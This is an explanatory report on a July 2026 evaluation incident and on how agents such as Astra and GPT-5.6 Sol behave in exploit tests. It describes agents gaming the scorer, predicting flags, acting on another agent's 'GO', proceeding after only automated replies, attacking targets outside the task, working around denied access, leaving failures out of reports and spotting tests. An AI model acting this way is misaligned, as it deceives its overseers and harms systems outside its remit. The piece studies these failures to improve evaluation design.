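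The right penalty per action is also hard to set. Suppose the agent that could work first and report later needs 400 actions for its attempt to fool the judge. A penalty slightly above 0.0001 per action brings the total over 0.04 and makes reporting immediately the better choice. But an honest exploit that takes 3,000 actions would then incur a penalty of more than 0.3, so an agent with a 25% chance of completing it would do better not to try.

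Penalising only the actions an agent takes after the flag appears would avoid penalising honest work, except in runs where the agent sees the flag early. But it would give agents another reason to avoid looking at their flags, as many did in July. It may be more practical to give every run a few hours at first and have the evaluator extend it only if a reviewer sees progress by permitted means. In July, the first such review would probably have shown that agents could calculate their flags. This is only a proposal, and it depends on reviewers recognising slow but real progress.

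### Asking how the work will be scored

An agent that is unsure of the scoring rule could ask what it is. Gomez argues that a person could have corrected the July agents' mistake after reading a report of what the agents believed about the scorer.

If an agent had asked whether a flag calculated from public information would count, a truthful answer alone would not have solved the problem, whether or not OpenAI checked the method. The question would have been more valuable than the answer, because OpenAI could have learned from it that the flags were predictable, stopped the test and replaced them.

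An evaluator can answer questions about the rules plainly, but it should give the same refusal in every test when an agent asks which runs it checks. If it answers when there is no check and refuses when there is one, agents can learn to treat a refusal as a sign that the run is being checked.

Someone also has to read the agent's questions, because otherwise asking for permission may delay a harmful action without preventing it. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated security tasks where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases its reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated.

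Agents also need to know who is answering their questions. In July, one agent treated another agent's "GO" as authorisation, so an evaluator would have to reply in a way that other agents cannot imitate. The experiments by Gomez and by Zhong and colleagues tested ways to report a fault or leave a task, but a channel for questions about scoring remains untested.

### What OpenAI undertook to change

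In its August 2026 account, OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes of the July incident. It says that agents rarely gave up, even when their tasks appeared impossible, and that some pursued riskier strategies as they reasoned more.

OpenAI's main remedy is to train agents to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. It is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward agents for correctly identifying broken tasks and for giving these responses when necessary. The reward is close to a credit $e$, except that it shapes the model's behavior before the test. OpenAI does not give the reward's size or explain how the graders verify that a task is broken.

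OpenAI promises more tests for misbehaviour such as reward hacking and unauthorised actions, including on models it uses only internally. It is also building tools to halt evaluation runs quickly, and wants runs to end automatically if staff do not respond to an alert. These tools would limit the damage from futile work, but they respond to signs of danger, so an agent that worked harmlessly for days might never trigger them. The plan does not include giving agents credit in capability scores for reporting that a task is impossible.

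The system card for Astra, published in September, reports early results from a test built from the hardest ExploitGym problems, in which OpenAI planted a second copy of the flag in a service outside the target. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted services in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had not trained Astra on copies of this test, but had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks during training.

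This is good evidence that Astra is less likely to leave the permitted target under such conditions. It does not show that Astra stops when a task is impossible, because a run counts as a success if Astra works on the real target until its budget is gone, even if it never reports that the task cannot be done.

Two other tests in the card are more relevant to stopping. In one, agents meet a barrier such as a denied-access message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the other, the task needs a web search but the search tool is unavailable. Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave this out of its final message. Astra therefore seems better at accepting and reporting that it cannot do something, but the card does not establish how much the new graders contributed to this.

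Astra also often reasoned about the ExploitGym test itself, mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible. An agent needs to consider that question to report a broken task honestly. But if it decides the evaluator made the task impossible on purpose, it may behave well because it has recognised a test.

The UK AI Security Institute's simulations suggest that training has not removed the need for clear rules. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.
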